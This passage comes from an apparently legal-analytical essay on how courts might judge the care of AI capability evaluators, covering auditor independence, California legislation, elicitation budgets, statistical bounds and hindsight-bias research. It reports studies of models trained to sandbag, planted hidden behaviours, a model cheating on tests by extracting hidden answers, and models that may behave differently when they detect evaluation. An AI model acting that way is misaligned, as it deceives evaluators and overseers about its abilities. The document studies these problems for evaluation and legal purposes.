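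A further difficulty is that the developer chooses the evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, on what evaluators had told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and names no evaluator. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the arrangement to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

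Company staff may feel the pressure too. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on such staff to tell them which tools and techniques bring out a model's full ability, and they may miss more of that ability if staff are afraid to talk.

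AEF-1 is meant to deal with conflicts of interest but may not do so completely. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that its members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and former employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the standard itself. The checklist asks whether staff on an evaluation currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. It does not ask about a job they left last month or one they have been offered, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. METR's review of Anthropic before the company's stock-market flotation included an evaluator who was discussing a job there, and METR could still correctly answer "No". METR did disclose the discussions, so in this instance it did more than the checklist required.

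Bak-Coleman also points out that no checklist can remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. His criticism mainly weakens AEF-1 as evidence that an evaluator was independent. It is less relevant to the quality of her tests, which AEF-1 hardly addresses.

Methods also go out of date quickly. OpenAI wrote in a post on third-party evaluations that many earlier tests treated a model like a chatbot, asking it a question and judging the answer, while current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as the company changes the system. Doctors may use a treatment for years while evidence on it builds up, but an AI evaluator may replace her method before anyone can learn whether it worked.

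Judges can allow for rapid change in evaluation methods by asking what evaluators did on the date of the test, as they do with doctors. But because methods change so quickly, it is doubtful that there was a common practice on any given date. One evaluator may have adopted a technique in March and another in August, and a claimant could fairly call the technique new or established depending on which of them gave evidence.

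These objections are strong against treating custom as the most that evaluators must do, because a habit of stopping when access runs out mainly shows what developers allow. They are much weaker against treating custom as the minimum. Evaluators have a reason to do too little because they depend on developers, so a step that nearly all of them take anyway is probably one they could not reasonably omit.

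### How California's legislators changed their minds

California faced a similar choice when it decided how much an AI audit should count in court. State senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. Later versions of the bill weakened the effect of their approval.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system | Nearest common-law rule |
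|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certified developer is immune from civil claims | None; even Bolitho lets a judge examine the reasoning |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the claimant proves otherwise | Bolam with the Bolitho qualification, loosely |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action | The T.J. Hooper rule |

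The comparison with Bolam is loose because a claimant could rebut the presumption with any persuasive evidence of carelessness, without showing that the auditor's opinion was illogical. The final version resembles Hand's opinion more closely, since a developer may show the jury its audit and the jury may still find the developer careless.

SB 813 governs claims over harm caused by an AI system and does not set the standard of care for the evaluator. The developer could rely on Ana's audit under the statute if the hospital sued it, but the statute does not specify how much weight her use of the same tests as other evaluators should carry if the hospital sued her. Her lawyer might argue that the legislators left the question open. The hospital's lawyer would answer that if an audit does not prove that the developer was careful, following auditors' customs can hardly prove that the auditor was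 careful.

The statute may still affect evaluators indirectly. Once a developer relies on an audit as evidence, a claimant has a strong reason to attack it and to call experts on what a competent audit would have included. Courts could then hear a good deal about evaluators' methods in cases where no evaluator is a defendant, and some of the arguments would already have been made when an evaluator is first sued.

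A second law, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. According to Random Lengths News, it also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A 2025 draft from the California Legislature applied to audits that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform. If that definition survived, the tests that METR and others run by voluntary agreement with developers would fall outside the law. The law's reporting and record-keeping duties might help a court more than the register, particularly if auditors have to keep transcripts that other experts can re-read.

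On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations he had commissioned from a group of experts. Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards for AI developers, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators adopt the recommendations, and if the standards cover how to test as well as when, an evaluator's position would become more like that of a driver at a red light, whose duty the law has already fixed. The recommendations are not currently binding. The European Union and Illinois have their own evaluation duties, but the EU's code of practice, for instance, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

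An official baseline could become the most that evaluators do in practice, although the T.J. Hooper rule would let a court demand more. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do only the minimum when they commission an assessment to satisfy a legal requirement. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided that they follow established best practices. That would make the content of those practices much more important, because an evaluator who departed from them could lose that protection.

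### What is settled enough to serve as a floor

The best-supported requirement is that an evaluator should report what she tested, with what access and settings, and whether that access was too limited. AEF-1 and the September letter both cover this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting checklist drawn up with experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Disclosure is a small burden, and METR already provides it in detail. An evaluator who hid a serious limitation would have trouble finding a colleague to defend her, unless the details were dangerous to publish or belonged to the developer.

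Evaluators should also not treat a model's failures as proof that it lacks an ability. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common errors that reviewers look for in a developer's safety argument. Because the Forum is the developers' own body, a defence expert could hardly reject this rule. It could serve the same role as the "absolute confidence" standard in Penney. It is less exacting, because it does not specify how many failures justify a conclusion, but an evaluator would breach it if she reported that a model could not do a task when she had only seen it fail.

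Someone should also check that the test works. The British institute requires proof that a task can be solved and a check of the logs for technical faults. One government body's requirements do not amount to a custom by themselves, but these add little work compared with the rest of an evaluation, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors who rerun tests often find errors in how the originals were run. An evaluator who recorded a model as incapable because the model's command line was broken would have the same kind of problem as the owner of the Hooper, whose master had a practically useless radio on board.

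By late 2026, a test of whether a model can do long, practical tasks should give the model suitable tools and a working scaffold. METR recommended this in 2024, and OpenAI's account of how testing has changed supports it. An evaluator who tested a model's hacking ability only by asking it questions in a chat window would therefore fall short of the minimum standard. Evaluators can still reasonably disagree about which competent scaffold to use.

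The broad rule on independence is settled. Both the AI Evaluator Forum and its critics agree that pay should not depend on the findings and that developers should not control evaluators. Breaking that rule would seriously damage the credibility of the evaluator and of any expert with similar ties. It would not prove that her testing was careless, because an evaluator with a serious conflict of interest may still run an excellent test. Isolating tests from the outside world could also become part of the minimum standard after the break-ins during Irregular's tests, but isolation protects bystanders and does not help uncover a missed capability.

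Evaluators have no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough. They share no standard number of attempts or tokens, no usual length of access and no accepted rule on when to train a model further. METR could not settle how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating even for its own purposes. A judge who looked to custom on any of these points would find only what individual evaluators did for specific clients.

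The wording of Ana's report therefore probably falls below the floor, but her decision not to spend a month training the model does not.

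## Whether anyone can estimate what a better test would have found

A judge cannot use custom to decide whether Ana should have trained the model for a month before she reported that it could not hack. The judge could use the Hand formula, but only with a figure for the chance that the training would have found something new. Under the Bolitho qualification, the judge does not need a figure, but Ana's experts could hardly have weighed the danger of missing something without some idea of how likely that was.

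### An unknown result and an unknown probability

Ana's lawyer will say that nobody knows what the training would have found, and the hospital's lawyer can agree. An insurer doesn't know whether a particular house will burn down next year, but it can set a premium because it has records of thousands of similar houses. The ophthalmologists in Helling had comparable experience with glaucoma. An evaluator needs a substitute for such records.

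An evaluator's own earlier tests are sometimes enough to make this estimate. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 animals, and eight of them belong to species she has caught only once. An estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953 puts the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species at about 8%, although she cannot say which species it will be. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI, with kinds of failure in place of species. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a kind of failure the testers have not yet seen. The limit stays valid however often they check it, so they can stop testing once it falls below a level they have chosen.

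This is close to a measured yield, and a developer worried about a coding assistant that deletes files could use it. It would help Ana less, because the method assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, or differ from them in a known way, whereas a criminal picks his prompts to get a particular result. It also estimates only what more testing of the same kind would find, and Ben wanted a different kind.

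### How much more a better test has found

The simplest way to improve a test is to let the model work for longer. In March 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular published results from running some of their private hacking tasks with far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

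A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expressed the gain as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and hacking, with five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. They treat their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve because they used only simple methods, which were more tokens, automatic summaries that let a model continue past its memory limit, and repeated chances to submit an answer. The gains varied a great deal between subjects, and on a set of medical questions every model levelled off within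 the usual budget. An evaluator therefore has good reason to expect more from a bigger budget when testing hacking, and much less reason when testing medical advice.

Evaluators can even predict some results without running the test. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on its hacking tasks by about the same amount. If a model solves 20% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 24% with 10 million, an evaluator can expect about 28% with 20 million. AISI advises evaluators to plot this curve and to treat the final score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops.

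Ana has no such curve, because her model never succeeded. Its failures may continue at every budget or end at the next increase. One of the institute's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and AISI reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million and counted only completed attacks would have recorded only failures. But the attack has 32 steps, so a tester who counted steps could have seen how far each model got and whether it got further with more tokens. An evaluator who keeps such partial results can try to extrapolate from them to larger budgets.

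Scaffolds also make a large difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same questions, which require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong answers halved the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this.

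*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of a set of programming problems with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Many teams had competed to build the best scaffold, often with those particular problems in mind. Nobody runs a public contest to get the most out of a model on biological weapons, so the best available scaffold for a dangerous task may be further from the best possible one than it is for programming.

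### One model, two scores on the same day

The widest gap of 2026 came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize that puts a model into an unfamiliar puzzle game without instructions and scores how efficiently it works out what to do. On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses (another word for scaffolds). According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on a harness that preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

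The better test, in which the model scored 99.9%, cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the one in which it scored 62.7%. It cost less because a model that remembers its earlier reasoning wastes less effort. At low reasoning effort, the gap in scores was much wider, at 98.0% against 17.5%.

A tester who had run only the Standard harness that day could not have known the other score, but she would have had reason to expect it to be higher. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. A tester in June would have had no such warning. The yield a careful person would have expected from the same omitted test therefore depends on the date.

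The games are only an analogy for a dangerous capability. ARC Prize points out that they have a narrow format with fixed rules and definite goals. Humans can solve all of them, so testers know what a perfect score is, whereas nobody knows the most that a model could do to help build a weapon. Nobody would have reported that a model scoring 62.7% could not play. A missed capability usually involves a score near zero, and a harness that turns a good score into an excellent one may not help a model that lacks the necessary knowledge. The better harness also relied on features that OpenAI had built for its own models. An outside evaluator may need the developer's help to use such features well, as when OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the Codex scaffold.

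### What thirty failures prove

An evaluator can estimate an upper bound on a model's success rate even when every attempt fails. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task each time it tries. The chance that it fails thirty times in a row is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4%, and it would be lower still if the success rate were higher. After thirty failures in thirty attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 10%.

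For n independent attempts without a success, the bound is the rate p at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the answer is close to 3/n. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 clean attempts for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Doctors have long used this "rule of three" to bound the risk of complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs.

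Ana's twenty attempts put an upper bound of about 14% on the success rate for each task. That is not reassuring if a criminal can try again. With a 10% chance per attempt, he would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. If each attempt cost him $10, as it did AISI, a 1% success rate would mean paying about $1,000 per success on average.

At the same prices, getting the bound down to 1% would take Ana 299 attempts, or about $3,000 per task. For 71 hacking tasks, the number that McFadyen and colleagues used, the total would be about $210,000. A judge could weigh that sum against the improvement in the bound, because both are known.

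But the calculation holds only for independent attempts. If a tool in the scaffold is broken, three hundred failures are really one failure repeated.

The bound also applies only to the method the tester used. Thirty failures with a standard scaffold put an upper bound on the model's success rate with that scaffold, but not on the rate with a web browser, after further training, or in response to a prompt that nobody thought of.

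*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this point. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the method is much likelier to succeed on a dangerous model than on a safe one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled tester succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one, so one failure by that tester cuts the odds of danger to a ninth of what they were. A list of fixed prompts might draw a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries from a dangerous model and once in 2,000 from an acceptable one. Matching the skilled tester's single failure would take about 4,400 clean prompts from that list.

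In the extended Hand formula, d is the skill of the method. In the worked example, d was 30%, and a clean result lowered q only from 2% to about 1.4%. If d had been 90%, the same result would have lowered q to 0.2%, and if d had been 1%, q would hardly have changed. Ana's log records how many attempts she made, but a judge cannot tell from it which of these values of d is right.

### Planting something and seeing who finds it

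Researchers can measure d directly by putting something into a model and asking testers who do not know the answer to look for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained two to do worse on certain tests than they could, which is called sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 working hours to say which were which without training the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and labelling all three harmless ones as sandbagging.

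The second team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and got two right. The training itself worked much better than these verdicts, which seem like poor evidence for Ben. Training on a single correct example from the same test brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try it everywhere and the researchers confirmed part of this only afterwards. Training on a different kind of test did not work, and neither did training a model only to stop refusing requests. If Ana's case resembled these experiments, the hospital might do better to name a short training run on the hacking tasks themselves than Ben's month on similar ones.

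However, training sometimes raised the scores of the harmless models too. An evaluator who treated every increase as a sign of concealment would raise false alarms, which count toward the burden B.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 56 models. The researchers planted behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, rather than abilities, so their rates are only indirect evidence about missed capabilities. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. The best tool succeeded in about 87% of runs on models trained with one combination of methods, but added little on those that resisted questioning most strongly. An evaluator of a commercial model seldom knows how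 it acquired an ability, so she would not know which rate to use.

Detection methods are also improving quickly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way of adjusting a model's internal activity that recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models. A related technique had failed in a 2025 study, so an expert who relied on that study would have underestimated what the newer technique could do. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another new method, which worked on all seven models tested. The researchers had selected those seven from thirteen because the planted behaviour was clear in them. The result is encouraging, but by the exact version of the rule of three, the method's failure rate could still be as high as about 35%.

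Planted abilities could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues let one team train models specifically to deceive the other, which may have made detection harder than in an ordinary evaluation. They also warn that their models may have been easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. They decline to estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models, across a trial and a final game, and one team of testers.

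These experiments cannot be used to estimate q, the chance that the capability is there, because the number of sandbagging models was chosen as part of the design. In the final game, it was two out of five.

### When the measurement breaks down

All these methods assume that testers can recognise a success. The clearest case in which they could not is METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR could not settle which runs to count. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it used its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such runs, and it considered none of these figures robust.

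More data would not have settled the matter. METR's interval around the lowest figure ran from 5 to 40 hours, but the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate more than twentyfold. Excluding the disputed runs removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Only the lowest of the three figures is reassuring against the 20-hour line that METR had used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Two honest experts could work from the same transcripts, make no arithmetical errors, and give a judge opposite answers by choosing different scoring rules.

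The scoring problem is even stranger in a hacking test, because breaking into the test's own files is some evidence of the skill the tester is looking for. Ana could reasonably report such a run separately, but she would struggle to justify leaving it out.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. That does not show that the model held back, and its cheating suggests that it was trying to score well. But if a model did hold back whenever it noticed a test, its attempts would no longer be independent. Three hundred failures would all result from the same policy, and the 3/n bound would describe only how the model performs when it detects a test. Kaur similarly argues that such a policy limits how much any number of prompts can reveal.

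An evaluator with access to reasoning traces can look for remarks about being tested. The traces will not help if the model recognises the test without writing it down, a problem that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies. METR regards GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as partly reassuring, since OpenAI had caught it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a cleaner record does not necessarily mean a lower q. METR adds that ordinary pre-release testing cannot settle the question, and that doing so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

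### Harm without a track record

The remaining inputs concern what happens after the test. To estimate h, the chance that a missed capability leads to harm, a court would ideally have a list of models whose evaluators had missed a capability and know how many of them criminals later used. No such list is available, because missed capabilities rarely come to light. Kaur describes the underlying rates for the most catastrophic kinds of misuse as contested and largely unmeasured. The calculation also shows the limits of testing alone. If a dangerous model would give a harmful answer to fewer than about 1.4 prompts in 100,000, and an acceptable model would do so half as often, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answer would not halve the odds that the model is dangerous.

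The values of d and h are also connected. An ability that appears only after a month of specialist training is hard for an evaluator to find and hard for a criminal to use, particularly if he can reach the model only through the developer's website. Multiplying a high d for Ben's training by the h for an ability that anyone could bring out with a prompt would exaggerate the value of the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, ties elicitation to the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved further, and that how much effort an evaluator should make remains an open question. Training can still help an evaluator assess the risk from criminals who cannot train a model themselves, if it reveals an ability that a clever prompt might later bring out.

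Developers' policies are some evidence of r, the chance that a finding would change the release decision. If a company has promised particular safeguards above a certain score, a court can infer that a result above that score would probably have triggered them. The policy is much less helpful for a result just below the threshold.

### What a court could put into the formula

The inputs differ in how much evidence supports them.

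| Input | Evidence available | Status |
|---|---|---|
| B, the burden | Prices per attempt, staff time, the developer's figures for delay; some experimental evidence on false alarms | Mostly measurable |
| d, for more attempts with the same method | The 3/n bound and curves of success against budget | Can be bounded if the attempts are independent |
| d, for a different method | Planted-ability experiments and studies of elicitation gains | Measured in experiments, uncertain for a real model |
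| q, the chance of a missed capability | Near misses, partial progress, results on similar models | An informed guess |
| r, the chance of a changed decision | The developer's published thresholds and past conduct | A guess, better when a clear threshold applies |
| h and L, the chance and size of harm | Few or no comparable cases | Guesses |

If a court had records of what an extra test found on earlier models, it would not need to estimate q and d separately. The break-even yield in the worked example was 0.4%. Suppose that in three of the last forty models, training had uncovered a dangerous ability that prompting had missed. The observed yield would be 7.5%, and Ana would struggle to argue that this was too low to justify the cost.

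A low yield is harder to prove. If training had found nothing in forty models, the 95% upper bound on its yield would still be about 7%. Bringing the bound below 0.4% would take about 750 models with no findings. A civil court does not require 95% confidence, but even at 50% Ana would need more than 170 such models, and few evaluators will have tested that many. Records of this kind will therefore help a claimant show that a test was worth running more often than they help an evaluator show that it was not.

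The break-even yield depends on h and L. If h were a tenth of its value in the example, the break-even yield would rise to 4%, still below the observed 7.5% (three discoveries in forty). If h were a hundredth of that value, the break-even yield would be 40% and Ana would win. An accurate record of yield is therefore enough to decide the case only when the experts' guesses about harm are not too far apart.

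Under the Bolitho qualification, the judge could use the same evidence without choosing a value for h. She could ask Ana's experts whether they had considered what larger budgets and further training revealed in other models, and why they expected this one to be different. A flat curve of partial progress would be a good reason. An expert who defended twenty attempts in late 2026 without knowing about AISI's results would find it hard to claim to have weighed the risk at all.

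## How judges, jurors and practitioners respond to each standard

The people who weigh the hospital's figures about elicitation will already know that a criminal got into its network. The law expects them to set that knowledge aside and judge Ana by what a careful evaluator could have known when she signed her report. Researchers have tested how well people do this, and whether jurors think about care as the legal tests assume. Others have studied how the threat of a lawsuit changes what people do. None of this research involved AI evaluators. The defendants were mostly cities, companies and doctors, so the findings apply to evaluators only by analogy.

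### Spectacles from the wrong year

The English rule against hindsight comes from Roe v Minister of Health (1954). On 13 October 1947, spinal anaesthetics left two men, Roe and Woolley, permanently paralysed after operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. As was common practice, the hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant. According to an expert at the trial, phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. British anaesthetists first learned of this risk from a textbook published in 1951, and by 1954 they were dyeing the phenol so that they could spot contaminated ampoules.

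The Court of Appeal found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning said that "we must not look at the 1947 incident with 1954 spectacles". The dye was a cheap precaution, but it was obvious only to someone who knew about the cracks. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before OpenAI published the two settings that raised its puzzle scores, was in a similar position.

Even the explanation that the court accepted in 1954 may have been wrong. Hutter reassessed the case in 1990 and thought the likelier cause was an acidic descaler left by mistake in the water used to sterilise the needles. If so, dyeing the phenol would not have protected the two men. Lawyers looking back at a missed capability could also blame the wrong omission, such as a lack of training when the real fault was a broken tool.

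### A drawbridge in Duluth

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can follow a rule like Denning's. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or a loose boat could jam under the bridge and flood the riverbank, causing $1 million of damage. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge, at a cost of $100,000 a year. The students only had to estimate whether the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10% a year, which would make the operator worth paying for.

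One group of 25 acted as members of a planning committee and heard the evidence before anything had happened, and 24% chose to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors and heard nearly the same evidence after a flood had damaged a bakery whose owner was suing the city. The judge in the recording told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 57% still found the city responsible.

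About half the jurors also heard a warning that hindsight is always 20/20, with an instruction to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made no detectable difference, as 56% of those who heard it found the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in earlier studies where such techniques worked, people had to state reasons why something else might have happened. A judge who must explain her decision in writing may come closer to doing this than a juror who only listens, though the experiment did not test judges.

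The task closely resembles the break-even method for the Hand formula, and hindsight more than doubled the share who put the probability above the threshold. Some students may also have decided whom to blame and then picked a number to match. Fourteen chose 5% and eleven chose 15%, on either side of the threshold, and those who reached the same decision gave similar estimates whether or not they knew about the flood. A judge using this method to decide whether the chance of a missed capability was above 1 in 75 could also pick an estimate to fit a decision already made.

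The experiment has limits. The students decided alone and received no instruction on the burden of proof, though such an instruction might have helped the city. A committee planning a budget may also approach the evidence differently from a jury assigning blame.

Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons reviewing operations and doctors assessing a diagnosis, so the professionals who testify under the Bolam test may also think a missed capability was more obvious than it was. The Hand formula is probably even more vulnerable to this bias, because whoever applies it has to estimate, after the fact, a probability of harm that may never have been written down.

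### Before anyone knows, and after

Most evaluations never produce a known outcome. Someone who reviews Ana's file before any harm occurs is, like the planning committee, free of hindsight, but she may still misjudge the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, so the committee, rather than the jury, may have been wrong. The evidence in the recording was too mixed to establish the right probability of a flood. An auditor who approves a thin evaluation because nothing has gone wrong may be underestimating the risk in the same way.

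The judgment may then change suddenly when the ability comes to light, even if nobody has been harmed. In one earlier study, students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit over an illegal police search. They were more sympathetic to the person suing when the search found nothing than when it found damning evidence, although the legality of a search does not depend on what it finds. A published prompt that unlocks a model's hacking ability could similarly make Ana's tests look careless before any criminal uses it.

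Actual harm may add a second distortion. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* separates hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. The published prompt would mainly produce hindsight bias, and the break-in at the hospital could produce both. Experiments by Bornstein (1998) and by Greene and colleagues (1999) also found a larger hindsight effect when the harm was worse, which is a particular worry when evaluators test for catastrophic abilities.

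Outcomes still deserve some weight, however. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that an outcome can be legitimate evidence of how risky a decision was, and that courts have treated such evidence inconsistently. Suppose, using invented figures, that one evaluator in five is careless, and that careless evaluators miss a dangerous ability in 5% of models and careful ones in 1%. In 1,000 evaluations, the 200 careless ones would produce ten misses and the 800 careful ones eight. Someone who knew only that an evaluator had missed a dangerous ability should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that she was careless from 20% to about 56%.

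If careful evaluators missed 4% instead, the same news would raise the chance only to about 24%. Nobody knows the true rates, which makes the inference hard to use. It is most useful when the evaluator kept poor records, and it matters much less once a court has Ana's transcripts, because they show directly what she did.

### What moves mock jurors

Hindsight affects how people estimate risk, but jurors may not be weighing risk against cost at all. In four experiments, Jaeger (2021, *The Empirical Reasonable Person*) had American adults recruited online decide short fictional negligence cases after reading a standard Delaware jury instruction. In every case, the defendant had not taken a precaution that would have prevented the injury. One defendant, a haulage company, had not bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides.

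In the first experiment, 99 people each decided four cases. Jaeger told them that either 90% or 10% of others in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution. He also told them what it cost and how much harm it could be expected to prevent. The reinforced trucks, for example, would save society $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than ordinary ones. Under the Hand formula, only the costs and benefits should matter. In the second experiment, with 111 people, he made the gap between costs and benefits much wider, in case the gap in the first had been too subtle. The third and fourth, with 60 and 53 people, varied only the share of others who would have taken the precaution.

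| What participants read | Share who found negligence |
|---|---|
| 90% of others would have taken the precaution | 77.3% |
| 10% of others would have taken the precaution | 50.5% |
| The precaution was worth its cost | 66.5% |
| The precaution was not worth its cost | 63.3% |

The first two rows combine all four experiments, and the last two rows combine only the first two experiments. Custom had a statistically significant effect, but cost did not. Jaeger cautions that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, and that these were the first experiments of their kind. But the cases stated the costs and benefits more clearly than any real trial about an evaluation could, and most participants still seemed not to use them.

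Following custom did not protect defendants well, either. In the first experiment, 42% of participants found negligence even when only 10% of others would have taken the precaution and it was not worth its cost. Jaeger suggests that some may have been applying something close to strict liability. He also found no clear tipping point, such as half of others taking the precaution. In the later experiments, findings of negligence seemed to rise fairly steadily with the share of others who would have been more careful. If three in ten evaluators train a model before testing it, a jury might hold that against Ana to some degree, even without a rule about how many adopters make a custom. In a field with a dozen organisations, one more adopter would raise the share by about eight percentage points.

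Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, explains why custom might influence a verdict without determining it. In three online experiments with 48, 59 and 217 people, he asked for the reasonable amount of various things and compared the answers with other people's estimates of the average and ideal amounts. For 85 to 90% of the items, the reasonable amount fell between the two. For example, participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal delay at 7 and the legally reasonable delay at 10. They were judging quantities, not whether a person had been careless.

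Jurors in Ana's case would probably have no idea how many attempts evaluators make on average, or how many they would ideally make, so the lawyers' experts would supply both numbers. The average would be hard to establish, and the ideal has no obvious limit, since METR advises evaluators to ideally do as much elicitation as possible. A hospital that gave jurors a very high ideal number might raise their idea of what was reasonable without showing that the extra attempts would have found anything.

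Further research suggests that Tobia's findings are not limited to Americans. Tobia et al. (2025) surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, Germany, India and the United States, and found that people share a core idea of reasonableness across legal systems and levels of legal expertise. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that the evidence counts against the view that ordinary people judge reasonableness by an intuitive cost-benefit analysis. On this evidence, the T.J. Hooper rule is closer to how jurors think than the Hand formula is.

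The response to each standard still depends on who is deciding. When Jaeger tried his materials on a small class of doctoral students in law and economics, nearly all of them applied the cost-benefit standard. Judges may also be easier than jurors to persuade with figures, and in England a judge normally decides a negligence claim alone. Nobody seems to have tested how mock jurors would judge an AI evaluator. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes using language models to simulate lay judgments, which would make a first attempt much cheaper than a survey. However, a court might reasonably hesitate to rely on an AI model's judgment about how carefully people should test AI models.

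### Writing the calculation down

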